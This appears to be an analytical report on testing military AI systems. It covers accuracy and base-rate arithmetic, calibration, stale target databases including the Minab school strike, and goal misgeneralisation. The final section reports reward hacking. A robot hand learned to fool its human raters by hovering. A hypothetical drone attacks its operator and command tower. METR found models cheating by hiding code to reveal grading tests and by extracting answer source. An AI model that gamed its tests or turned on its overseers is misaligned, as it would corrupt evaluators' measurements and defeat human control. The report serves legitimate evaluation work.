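# Verifying what a military AI system is optimising for

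## What an accuracy score measures and what an objective is

Armed forces use machine-learning systems to find targets in imagery, steer uncrewed vehicles and, more recently, help staff officers plan. The rules such a system follows come from a training process, which adjusts a very large number of parameters until the system scores well on examples. Engineers set up this process but do not write the rules themselves. Verifying what the system is optimising for means finding out which rules it learned and whether they are the ones its commanders wanted.

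This work is part of test and evaluation (T&E), the disciplined collection and judging of evidence about how a system behaves. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) quotes the US directive on autonomous weapons, which requires the Pentagon's chief operational tester to judge whether a weapon has met standards for rigorous testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, adds the aim of matching a system's design to operational needs. In the Air Force process, as the National Academies describe it, evaluators compare expected with actual performance against thresholds in a master plan. These thresholds are usually numbers, so vendors present numerical results.

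Suppose a vendor reports 98% correct target identification. The test authority then knows that the model's answers matched the labels for 98% of a chosen set of images. It does not know what kinds of mistakes made up the other 2%, how the model would do on images unlike those, or what in the images its answers depended on. More testing of the same kind can reveal more about the mistakes, but it cannot establish what the answers depended on.

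### What the percentage counts

A detector that looks for one type of object, say a missile launcher, can be right in two ways and wrong in two. A true positive is a launcher that it flags, and a false positive is a flag on something else. A false negative is a launcher that it misses, and a true negative is an image without a launcher that it correctly passes over. Accuracy adds the true positives to the true negatives and divides by the number of images. When targets are rare, that can flatter a useless system: if 2% of the images hold a launcher, a detector that never flags anything scores 98%. Testers therefore report two other measures:

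- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives). Of everything flagged, how much was really a launcher?
- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). Of all the launchers there, how many did the detector find?

Accuracy, recall and precision can differ widely for the same network. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, trained a network on satellite images of 101 Chinese missile sites. In cross-validation (train on four fifths of the images, test on the remaining fifth, and rotate), it averaged 99.4% accuracy. They then ran it over about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China with 16 known sites. It found all 16 but also flagged 338 other places, so recall was 100% and precision 4.5%. The network had not deteriorated, but the search covered some 19.7 million image tiles, and a very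 small error rate on that many tiles still produces hundreds of false alarms. An analyst can work through a list of 354 candidates, but nobody could use the same list as targets for a weapon.

Cross-validation is one way of using a held-out test set, which contains images that the developers keep back from training so that a model cannot score well by memorising them. This safeguard only tests the model on images from the same source, so any bias in how people collected the training images will normally affect the held-out images too.

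Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and tested and those in which it is used. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a general's account of one case. An experimental recognition program was first given slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile at a time, and then data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from nearly overhead. On the second set it was right about 25% of the time, but its stated confidence was 90%. An authority therefore cannot rely on the system's stated confidence to reveal the shift.

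Weather and new sensors can change the conditions a system faces, and an opponent can change them deliberately. The National Academies note that an adversary can use camouflage and deception, or alter the environment, to make a model misclassify an object without touching its software. This report uses "adversarial novelty" to mean new conditions that an opponent creates or selects to make the system fail. A condition that appears once in a thousand random test images can appear every time once an opponent has found it, so its frequency in random testing may not predict its frequency in use.

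### The launcher and the pad

Suppose a model is trained to detect mobile missile launchers (heavy trucks that carry, raise and fire a missile) in overhead imagery. Every launcher in the training photographs is on a pad of cleared dirt, because analysts knew to look there. The photographs without launchers show fields, roads and towns. The rules "flag the long vehicle with the missile on its back" and "flag the cleared pad" therefore give the same answers. The held-out images come from the same collection, so a model that follows either rule could score 98% on them.

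The example is hypothetical but close to real work. Cannaday and colleagues also trained detectors for the parts of a missile site, including launchers and launch pads, which they say generally sit together. For the launcher detector, they first took negative examples from nearby land outside the sites. In a second version, they added missiles and empty launch pads to the negatives. Recall in cross-validation fell from 99.72% to 97.51%. They interpret the change as, in effect, training the detector "to ignore the background", meaning the pad.

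That is what one would expect if the first detector had relied on the pads, but it doesn't prove that it did. The second training set also had about four negatives for every positive, compared with about one in the first, and that alone tends to make a detector flag less often. And 97.51% is still high, so a network can evidently learn to tell a launcher from an empty pad when its training images require it to.

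A pad is good evidence of a missile site. When the task was to find whole sites, a pad detector used alone as a filter cut the false alarms from 338 to 9, but it also missed 3 of the 16 real sites. When the task is to find the launcher's current position, the pad is a proxy, meaning a feature that coincides with the intended one in training but may not do so in use.

### Three objectives

Which of those descriptions fits the pad depends on what somebody asked for, and "objective" can mean at least three things.

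The intended objective is what the system should achieve according to commanders and the law. In this case, it should flag launchers wherever they are and not flag a fuel tanker parked on cleared ground.

The specified objective is what training rewards, through labels, a loss function or a reward signal. For the launcher detector, it is agreement with the analysts' labels. Even if every label is correct, training on these photographs rewards the pad rule exactly as much as the launcher rule.

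The learned objective is the rule or goal that best explains the trained system's behaviour, including in situations it was not trained on. The other two do not determine it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal reason. Training picks one function from a large family, which may contain two functions, $f_{\theta_1}$ and $f_{\theta_2}$, that both perform well on the training data but differ on other data. Which one training picks depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters.

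DeepMind's safety researchers drew a similar division in 2018. Analytics India Magazine reported their terms "ideal specification", for the designer's wishes, and "design specification". *AI and safety* (Alexander, 2018), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, discussed the contrast between the "ideal" and the "revealed" specification and remarked that the problem is not restricted to machine learning, or even to software. That seems right, and a test authority has met contractors who satisfied the letter of a requirement but not its purpose. With machine learning, however, nobody can read the learned objective off the design documents. A system may satisfy the specified objective in a way that defeats the intended one (specification gaming), or competently pursue a proxy in new conditions even though its training feedback was correct (goal misgeneralisation).

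### What "optimising for" means in three kinds of system

Asking what an image classifier is optimising for means asking which features of an image drive its output. Training optimises something, but the finished network only takes in an image and computes a label. The phrase "optimising for" is misleading here because it suggests a system with aims, and a classifier need not have goals in any richer sense than responding to certain features.

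MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the main benchmark for recognising vehicles by radar for over 25 years. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues examined a network trained to recognise military targets in such images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) gives their figures: accuracy dropped from 98% to 33% when they removed the clutter around the vehicle, and to 27% when they masked the vehicle. Some of the drop may have occurred because images with a part missing are unusual. A vendor could have reported the 98% in good faith. Yet *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reports a network trained on MSTAR that relied only on information from the target. The two results need not conflict, because different networks can learn different rules from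 the same images, and either rule can produce a high score.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning maps observations to actions, and its actions change what it observes next. A reward signal shapes the policy during training. For example, a policy that flies a drone might earn reward for every second a launcher stays in the camera's view. The policy is optimising for whatever outcome it brings about across varied circumstances, which might be keeping the launcher in view or keeping the camera over the pad where the launcher is parked. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well. Their definition requires no inner representation of the goal and no "desire" to pursue it. It also allows several goals to fit the same behaviour, as both of the drone's possible goals do while launchers stay parked.

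Language-model agents are language models with access to tools, which break a task into steps and carry them out. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, list military systems for command, targeting and report synthesis, including the American Defense Llama, a language-model tool that had reached the demonstration stage. If such an agent has to schedule the search for launchers, a verifier needs to know which goals guide its plans. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They considered it an open question how far networks without an explicit planning component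 do this. The operator's written order is not enough to establish the agent's goals, because the order is an input and what the agent does with it depends on what training produced.

### Unable to tell, or acting on something else

Systems of all three kinds can fail in two ways that call for different remedies. A capability failure occurs when the system cannot determine what the task requires or cannot do it. In an objective failure, the system is able to do both but acts on something other than what the task requires.

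Many military failures look like capability failures. Air Force Times, drawing on Pentagon data published in 2024, reports that Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy is below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Changing the system's objective would not restore the information that cloud removes from an image. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* covers an experiment in machine-generated courses of action. An official gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. The official expected later versions to take weather into account, which is a reasonable hope for a capability failure.

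Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated world, where it could copy an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated skilfully around the obstacles and followed the bot, and was penalised repeatedly even though it could observe the penalties. It scored well below zero, whereas an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

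Ngo and colleagues explain why more capability would cure one problem and worsen the other, using the example of a system that plans with two learned models. A transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, estimates how good a state is. A better transition model means fewer blunders, but if the reward model is systematically biased, better prediction only makes the system more effective at reaching the wrong states. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a think-tank paper on alignment in national security, applies the point to targeting by arguing that a system that has learned to target the wrong things may just become better at finding them. If the launcher detector learned the pad rule, sharper imagery will let it pick out faint and half-overgrown pads that it used to miss.

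Real classifiers show a hint of this. Shaya compared an ordinary image network with SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Both scored 99.1% on MSTAR. When Shaya trained and tested them on images with the vehicle blanked out, the ordinary network scored 73.3% and the radar model 79.2%, where guessing would give 10%. Pretraining on radar may have made the model better at reading terrain, although Shaya did not test that explanation and tried only one such model. The scores on blanked-out images also measure how much each network can extract from the background alone, which is not quite the same as how much it uses the background when the vehicle is there.

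The distinction is hard to apply. If the detector misses a launcher on a tarmac road, it may be unable to make out the shape against asphalt, or it may make out the shape but not use it to identify launchers. Shah and colleagues propose a provisional test, which is to see whether the system becomes good at the task with only a little further tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. If a handful of tarmac images is enough, the detector probably had the ability already. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) is more sceptical. It argues that behaviour alone cannot show which goal, if any, a system has learned, that in real settings a wrong goal often brings capability failures with it, and that systems with badly wrong goals are therefore unlikely to be deployed. That conclusion holds only if somebody tests the system in conditions that expose the wrong goal.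 A system that detects pads would still look competent on photographs of launchers on pads, which are the photographs behind the vendor's 98% figure.

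## How to read a target-identification accuracy figure

A test authority can redo most of the calculation behind a vendor's 98% accuracy figure with simple arithmetic if the vendor supplies the inputs. These are mostly counts: how many targets and how many other objects the test images contained, how many of each the detector flagged, and on how many separate occasions the images were collected. The authority also needs to know how the detector's stated confidence compared with its results, and who determined the correct answers. If the vendor can't supply this information, the 98% should carry very little weight.

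### Rare targets and false alarms

A detector might have 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of the objects that aren't targets. In a region where one object in 1,000 is a target, it would flag 95 of the 100 targets among 100,000 objects, along with 999 of the 99,900 other objects. An analyst would therefore receive 1,094 alarms, of which 95, or about 9%, are real. The detector would be right about 98,996 of the 100,000 objects, so the vendor could truthfully call it 99% accurate.

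Write $\pi$ for the share of objects that are targets, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-alarm rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this formula to the same detector, with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, in five different places.

| Share of objects that are targets | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
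| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

The top row matters because developers often build test sets with roughly equal numbers of targets and non-targets, since labelling 999 empty fields for every launcher is tedious and expensive. Precision measured on such a set applies only where about half of all objects are launchers. Better recall hardly helps when targets are rare. At one target in 1,000 and the same false-alarm rate, 91% of alarms would be false even if the detector found every target. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,050 for half the alarms to be real, and to about 1 in 9,500 for nine in ten to be real.

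So the authority has to estimate how common targets will be where the system is going, and that intelligence estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate also changes with the task, because targets are more common inside the fence of a known missile base than across the whole province around it. Those two searches therefore need different rows of the table.

Vendors can also mislead, sometimes unintentionally, in how they pair the two rates. A detector gives each object a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms, so both rates have to come from the same setting. The unit also matters, because at about 30 video frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means a false alarm roughly every three seconds.

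### How many independent trials

If the 98% comes from 50 launchers, of which the detector missed one, the true miss rate could easily be higher than 2%. The usual way to show how much higher is a 95% upper confidence bound, the miss rate at which a result this good would occur only 5% of the time. Here, that bound is about 9%. Cannaday and colleagues' network found all 16 known missile sites in its search area, but the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 17% on its miss rate.

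When a test produces no failures at all, there is a handy shortcut. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 47,000 trials in total.

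Even a standard as strict as one wrong identification in 10,000 would probably allow an error in a large air campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the American air campaign that began in February 2026. At that error rate, a campaign this large would have about a 73% chance of including at least one wrong identification.

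Thirty thousand frames of video from 100 flights amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials, because consecutive frames show the same vehicle in the same light. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of frames per flight and $\rho$ measures how alike frames from one flight are. With 300 frames per flight and $\rho = 0.5$, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 200 independent trials, and getting through them with no errors puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate.

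Two papers from 1993 applied this arithmetic to safety-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered standards like the one in civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for a single unit, or 340 years for a thousand units running in parallel. Butler and Finelli then examined ways to avoid this much testing. Engineers can extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as they fix bugs, but they have to extrapolate far beyond any data. Engineers can also have several teams write separate versions and let the versions vote, but the failure probabilities multiply only if the versions fail independently. Experiments had found that programs by different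 teams failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Showing by test that the versions do fail independently would take as much testing as showing the reliability directly.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini asked how confident an observer with no strong prior opinion should be after a long run of trials without failure. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, then after $n$ failure-free trials the chance that the next $m$ will also be failure-free is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. With $m = n$ that is about one half, so thirty thousand failure-free trials give about even odds that the next thirty thousand will be failure-free. Anyone who claims much more than that is relying on beliefs from elsewhere, such as experience with similar products or mathematical proof, and Littlewood and Strigini judged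 that none of these could support a claim at the highest levels of dependability.

For finding tanks, it seems reasonable to ask only that a detector do better than people, who often misidentify vehicles, and not that it fail just once in a billion times. That standard is less reassuring for the errors that matter most, such as flagging a protected building. A claim that the system flags fewer than one protected building in 10,000 needs about 30,000 independent tests on schools, clinics and similar buildings. Strictly speaking, the developer has to repeat those tests whenever it retrains the model, because retraining produces a different program.

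So many trials would be hard to collect. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that pictures of pedestrians are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles, and that researchers increasingly generate artificial images to fill the gap. Those help, but 10,000 images from one generator share that generator's errors. Public benchmarks don't offer much either. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, counted 8,208 benchmarking studies of language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022, and found that only about 2% of such studies concerned defence. Most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity.

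### Errors that pass down a chain

A detector's accuracy figure measures only the detector, but a commander acts on the output of a whole sequence of steps. One model detects an object, another classifies it, a third matches it with other intelligence, and further software ranks it and proposes a weapon. If five steps are each right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error makes the final output wrong, the sequence is right $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of the time.

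Independence between the steps' errors is again an assumption, but its effect can be bounded. The sequence is right 75% of the time if no two of the five steps ever go wrong on the same case, and 95% of the time if they all go wrong on the same cases. The real figure lies in between, and the vendor can find it only by testing the whole sequence.

Developers normally test the second step on clean inputs, so its 95% figure may not hold when it receives the first step's mistakes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, described this problem in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. In her example from Gaza, a language model translated a word for "payment" in an intercepted Arabic message as "payload", and the mistranslation put people on a target list. Somebody caught that mistake, but a classifier later in the process would have had no way to detect it.

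Published numbers for whole targeting chains are scarce. *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, an essay by benvanroo, gives some estimates. He worked in the Project Maven ecosystem and now runs a company that sells AI to the Pentagon. For a system without a language model, he suggests 80–85% for identifying entities, 85–90% for locating them, 65–75% for filtering out unlawful targets, 75–80% for setting priorities and 85–95% for assigning weapons and firing. Multiplied together, these give 28–44%. That range shouldn't be quoted as the accuracy of any real system, because he calls his values illustrative and because the multiplication counts a valid target as a failure if it is only ranked wrongly. His lowest estimate is for the legal filter, the step where he says failure is most lethal, which is notable given his commercial interest in the field.

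If three reviewers each catch 90% of wrong targets and work from independent information, one wrong target in 1,000 gets past all three. But if they all consult the same database and the error is in the database, the second and third reviewers may not catch any wrong targets that the first one missed.

### Whether the stated confidence means anything

Most detectors attach a confidence to each answer. A model is well calibrated if these confidences match its results, so that among the objects it labels "launcher" with 90% confidence, about 90% are launchers. Testers check this by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. One common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps, giving bins with more answers more weight:

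$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Good calibration doesn't make a model useful. On a test set that is half launchers, a program that answers "launcher, 50%" every time has an expected calibration error of zero.

The standard warning is the Air Force program whose accuracy fell to about 25% after a change of sensor. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described it in December 2021, was more worried by its 90% confidence than by its low accuracy, and called it "confidently wrong". If 90% was its average confidence, an operator who trusted that figure would expect 10 errors in every 100 identifications and get about 75. A rule that sent identifications with over 85% confidence to analysts first would have moved the errors to the front of the queue.

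Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, which is a fair but incomplete explanation. The case is also thinly documented. His phrase, that the program was confident it was right 90% of the time, could mean an average confidence of 90% or high confidence in nine cases out of ten, and his published remarks don't include the number of images. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was talking about an experimental program and a second set of sensor data. The case is good evidence that a large gap can appear when the sensor changes, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens.

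A model's confidence scores can become miscalibrated when targets become more or less common, even if the sensor stays the same. If a model is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the objects are launchers, a score of 90% means the odds in favour of a launcher are 9 to 1. The odds were even before the model saw the image, so the image multiplied them by nine. Where one object in 1,000 is a launcher, the same image still multiplies the odds by nine, but they start at 1 to 999, so the chance that the object is a launcher is about 0.9%. The model will still display 90%. Developers can correct for this if they know the new share of targets, but that is the same uncertain estimate that the precision calculation required.

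### Sixty per cent against eighty-four

The accuracy figures of 60% for Maven and 84% for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, so Maven's figure describes the software of that time. Accounts of the comparison differ on what was being identified and on the conditions in which accuracy dropped. In an account carried by Nordot, the task was identifying a tank, and the algorithms' accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Other outlets write of "objects" in general. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) links the drop below 30% to desert terrain where weather can quickly change the landscape, and lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as known difficulties.

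Most of the questions above have no public answer for these figures. "Correctly identify a tank 84% of the time" seems to describe recall, in which case neither number measures false alarms. The accounts don't give the number of images or establish that people and software were tested on the same ones. The accuracy of both may have risen or fallen since, if the software uses new models or people have less time per image.

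The comparison also tests software and people separately, but armed forces use them together. The 2024 figures therefore can't show whether a detector that scores 60% would improve the work of an analyst who scores 84%, by finding vehicles the analyst would have missed, or worsen it, by raising false alarms. CSIS recommends "uplift studies", in which people perform the same task with and without the AI. Such a study could show which effect the detector has.

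No official figures seem to have replaced those from 2024. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) still cited the 60% in March 2026, during the Iran war. In an interview that summer, Khlaaf put the baseline accuracy of such systems at 30 to 60% and compared their use to indiscriminate targeting. She gave no source, and her range matches the 2024 figures, so it probably shouldn't count as new evidence. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. These figures are also for older models, but they show that any single accuracy percentage for Maven is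 specific to the place and season in which it was measured.

### The record behind the label

Every calculation so far assumes that the labels are true. In practice, each label is a judgement someone made on a particular date, so testers who score a system against a target database are measuring how often it agrees with the database.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. An official told NPR that a preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). As of early July, the administration had not directly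 accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026). Pentagon officials plan to hold back the full report until after the November elections, according to the Straits Times article.

The building once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A wall separating it from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images analysed by The Washington Post (2026) show separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area from 2017. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on Los Angeles Times reporting, says that an American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. People reviewed the building several times without updating the database, reportedly using seven-year-old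 imagery.

Because that database lists the school as a military facility, a classifier scored against it would gain a point for giving the building the same label and lose one for using the playground to identify it correctly as a school.

The size of the distortion is easy to calculate for a task with two possible answers. Suppose 5% of the records are wrong and a classifier disagrees with 2% of all records. The classifier is wrong whenever it agrees with a wrong record or disagrees with a correct one. It scores 98%, but its true accuracy is between 93%, if every disagreement falls on a correct record, and 97%, if every disagreement falls on a wrong one. A perfect classifier would score only 95%, so a buyer comparing scores would choose the less accurate system. Correcting for this requires people to establish the truth afresh for a random sample of the test cases, using current imagery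 and other sources, and to record the date of every label. This is slow, but further testing against the database cannot replace it.

Whether AI contributed to the Minab strike is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) made an early case for human error, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound was a deliberate target, of the sort that officers select well in advance from lists built up over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. By their account, analysts either missed the changes in the imagery or noticed them and didn't record them. Klare quotes officials who told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". The legal scholar Crootof (2026) also holds the Pentagon responsible in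 *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

Other reporting points to Maven, which was in use across the campaign with Anthropic's language model Claude built in. According to Military Times, it generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's own preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. In September, Bloomberg published a reconstruction based on officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry. According to the summary in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, some personnel expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and confidence in the site's classification as military stayed high through every stage of review. The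 Straits Times article lists over-reliance on AI among the causes investigators found. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* quotes the reply from Palantir, which makes Maven, that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Palantir also said there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

Both accounts rely largely on unnamed sources with interests to protect, and Albergotti declared the suspicion of AI wrong within three weeks of the strike, when the formal inquiry had barely begun. The later reporting draws on that inquiry, which gives it some advantage, but outsiders can't check it until the Pentagon publishes the findings. The accounts differ less than their headlines suggest, since both say that people let the record go out of date. It is still disputed whether people then relied on software to catch the error, and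 whether the software was ever supposed to catch it. None of this reporting shows that a model misidentified a current image of a school as a naval base, so the Minab strike is not evidence of how accurately Maven's detectors identify objects in images.

If users expect a system to catch stale records, somebody has to test whether it does, and there is evidence that this test is missing. *Measuring the Machines that Kill* proposes testing this directly by planting entries known to be out of date and checking whether the language model flags them or describes them as if they were current. The model could plausibly hide the problem. An analyst can see on an ordinary database screen that a field is empty or that the last check was in 2013, but a fluent paragraph about the same facility may leave that out. According to the New Indian Express article, Palantir has since added functions to Maven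 for re-examining the intelligence behind a target, and the evaluation company Vals has run an experiment with imagery of Minab. An accuracy figure for the new functions would need its own reference, made by people who know which records are stale.

Results from actual operations could supplement accuracy figures, but the records are worse than the public might assume. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that machine learning helped identify the targets of that night's strikes, more than 85 of them. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI in the targeting process, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85. Unless the command can tell which strikes used AI, it can't work out how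 often AI-assisted strikes go wrong.

### What a sound figure establishes

Suppose a vendor tests a detector properly, using 1,000 launchers from 1,000 separate occasions, with every label confirmed by independent analysts from fresh imagery, and the detector misses 20. The authority can then state with 95% confidence that the detector's recall averages at least 97% on launchers drawn from the same source in the same proportions. It can use this figure to compare two products fairly and to check whether an update has made things worse. With the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common targets are, a commander can also work out how many analysts to assign.

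The recall figure is still an average over whatever the collection contained. Of those 1,000 launchers, 970 might stand on cleared pads and 30 on roads or under trees. A detector that finds 965 of the first group and 15 of the second has 98% recall overall but only 50% away from the pads, and an opponent who reads the same imagery can choose to park there. The 50% is also uncertain, because finding 15 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate between about 31% and 69%.

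## How a trained system comes to pursue something else

A detector that finds nearly every launcher on a cleared pad but only half of those elsewhere has probably learned to rely on the pad. The fix depends on the cause. The engineers may have rewarded the wrong thing, in which case they have to change the labels or the reward. But training can also produce this reliance when every label is right, and then they need different training images.

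### Rewards that miss the point

In a well-known case of specification gaming from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better attempt, and the hand was trained on their judgements. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists this among the early cases, along with a boat that circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing its race.

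The researchers intended the hand to hold the ball, but they rewarded clips that people preferred. Holding and hovering looked alike from a single camera angle, and hovering is easier. Training reinforced whatever movements won the comparison, so the hand could mislead people without any intent to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Any military reward that depends on a sensor has the same weakness. If a policy earns points whenever imagery appears to show a burning target, it will also earn points for setting decoys on fire.

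The best-known military example is a hypothetical one, in which a drone attacks its own operator. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference that this had happened in a simulation. He later said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. TWZ reported that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated".

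In the story, a drone looks for surface-to-air missile sites and, as PolitiFact summarises it, a human gives the final instruction. The operator sometimes forbids a strike, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", as Verdict quotes Hamilton, so it kills the operator. Its trainers then deduct points for killing the operator. The drone responds by destroying the tower that carries the operator's commands, according to the passage quoted in Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*.

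Some invented numbers show why the penalty fails. Suppose each site is worth one point and the operator forbids strikes on three out of ten. A drone that obeys scores 7, and a drone that kills the operator and strikes all ten sites scores 10. A five-point penalty for killing the operator lowers the second score to 5, which is less than the score for obeying. But a drone that destroys the tower and strikes all ten sites still scores 10. The reward includes no term for obeying the operator, so each new penalty discourages only one way of disobeying.

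Hamilton said in a statement reported in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He is partly right, because a reward of this kind would favour attacking the operator and the tower. But a real policy would learn to do so only if its simulator allowed those attacks and it tried them often enough in training for the higher reward to reinforce them. A drone that cannot fire without an explicit "yes" would also gain nothing by attacking the person who gives it. The story clearly illustrates an incomplete reward, but it is not evidence of how often trained systems behave this way.

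Language models provide better evidence of that. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

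When METR counted these attempts as failures, its estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, over twenty times the lowest estimate, and an evaluator who let software count the passes would have reported this figure. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

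GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated in that set-up, but other models cheat too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) and Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* both report that, in METR's wider study of models from several companies, agents cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on the longest tasks. Rogero also describes an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. The audit judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The auditor was also a model, so that percentage is less certain.

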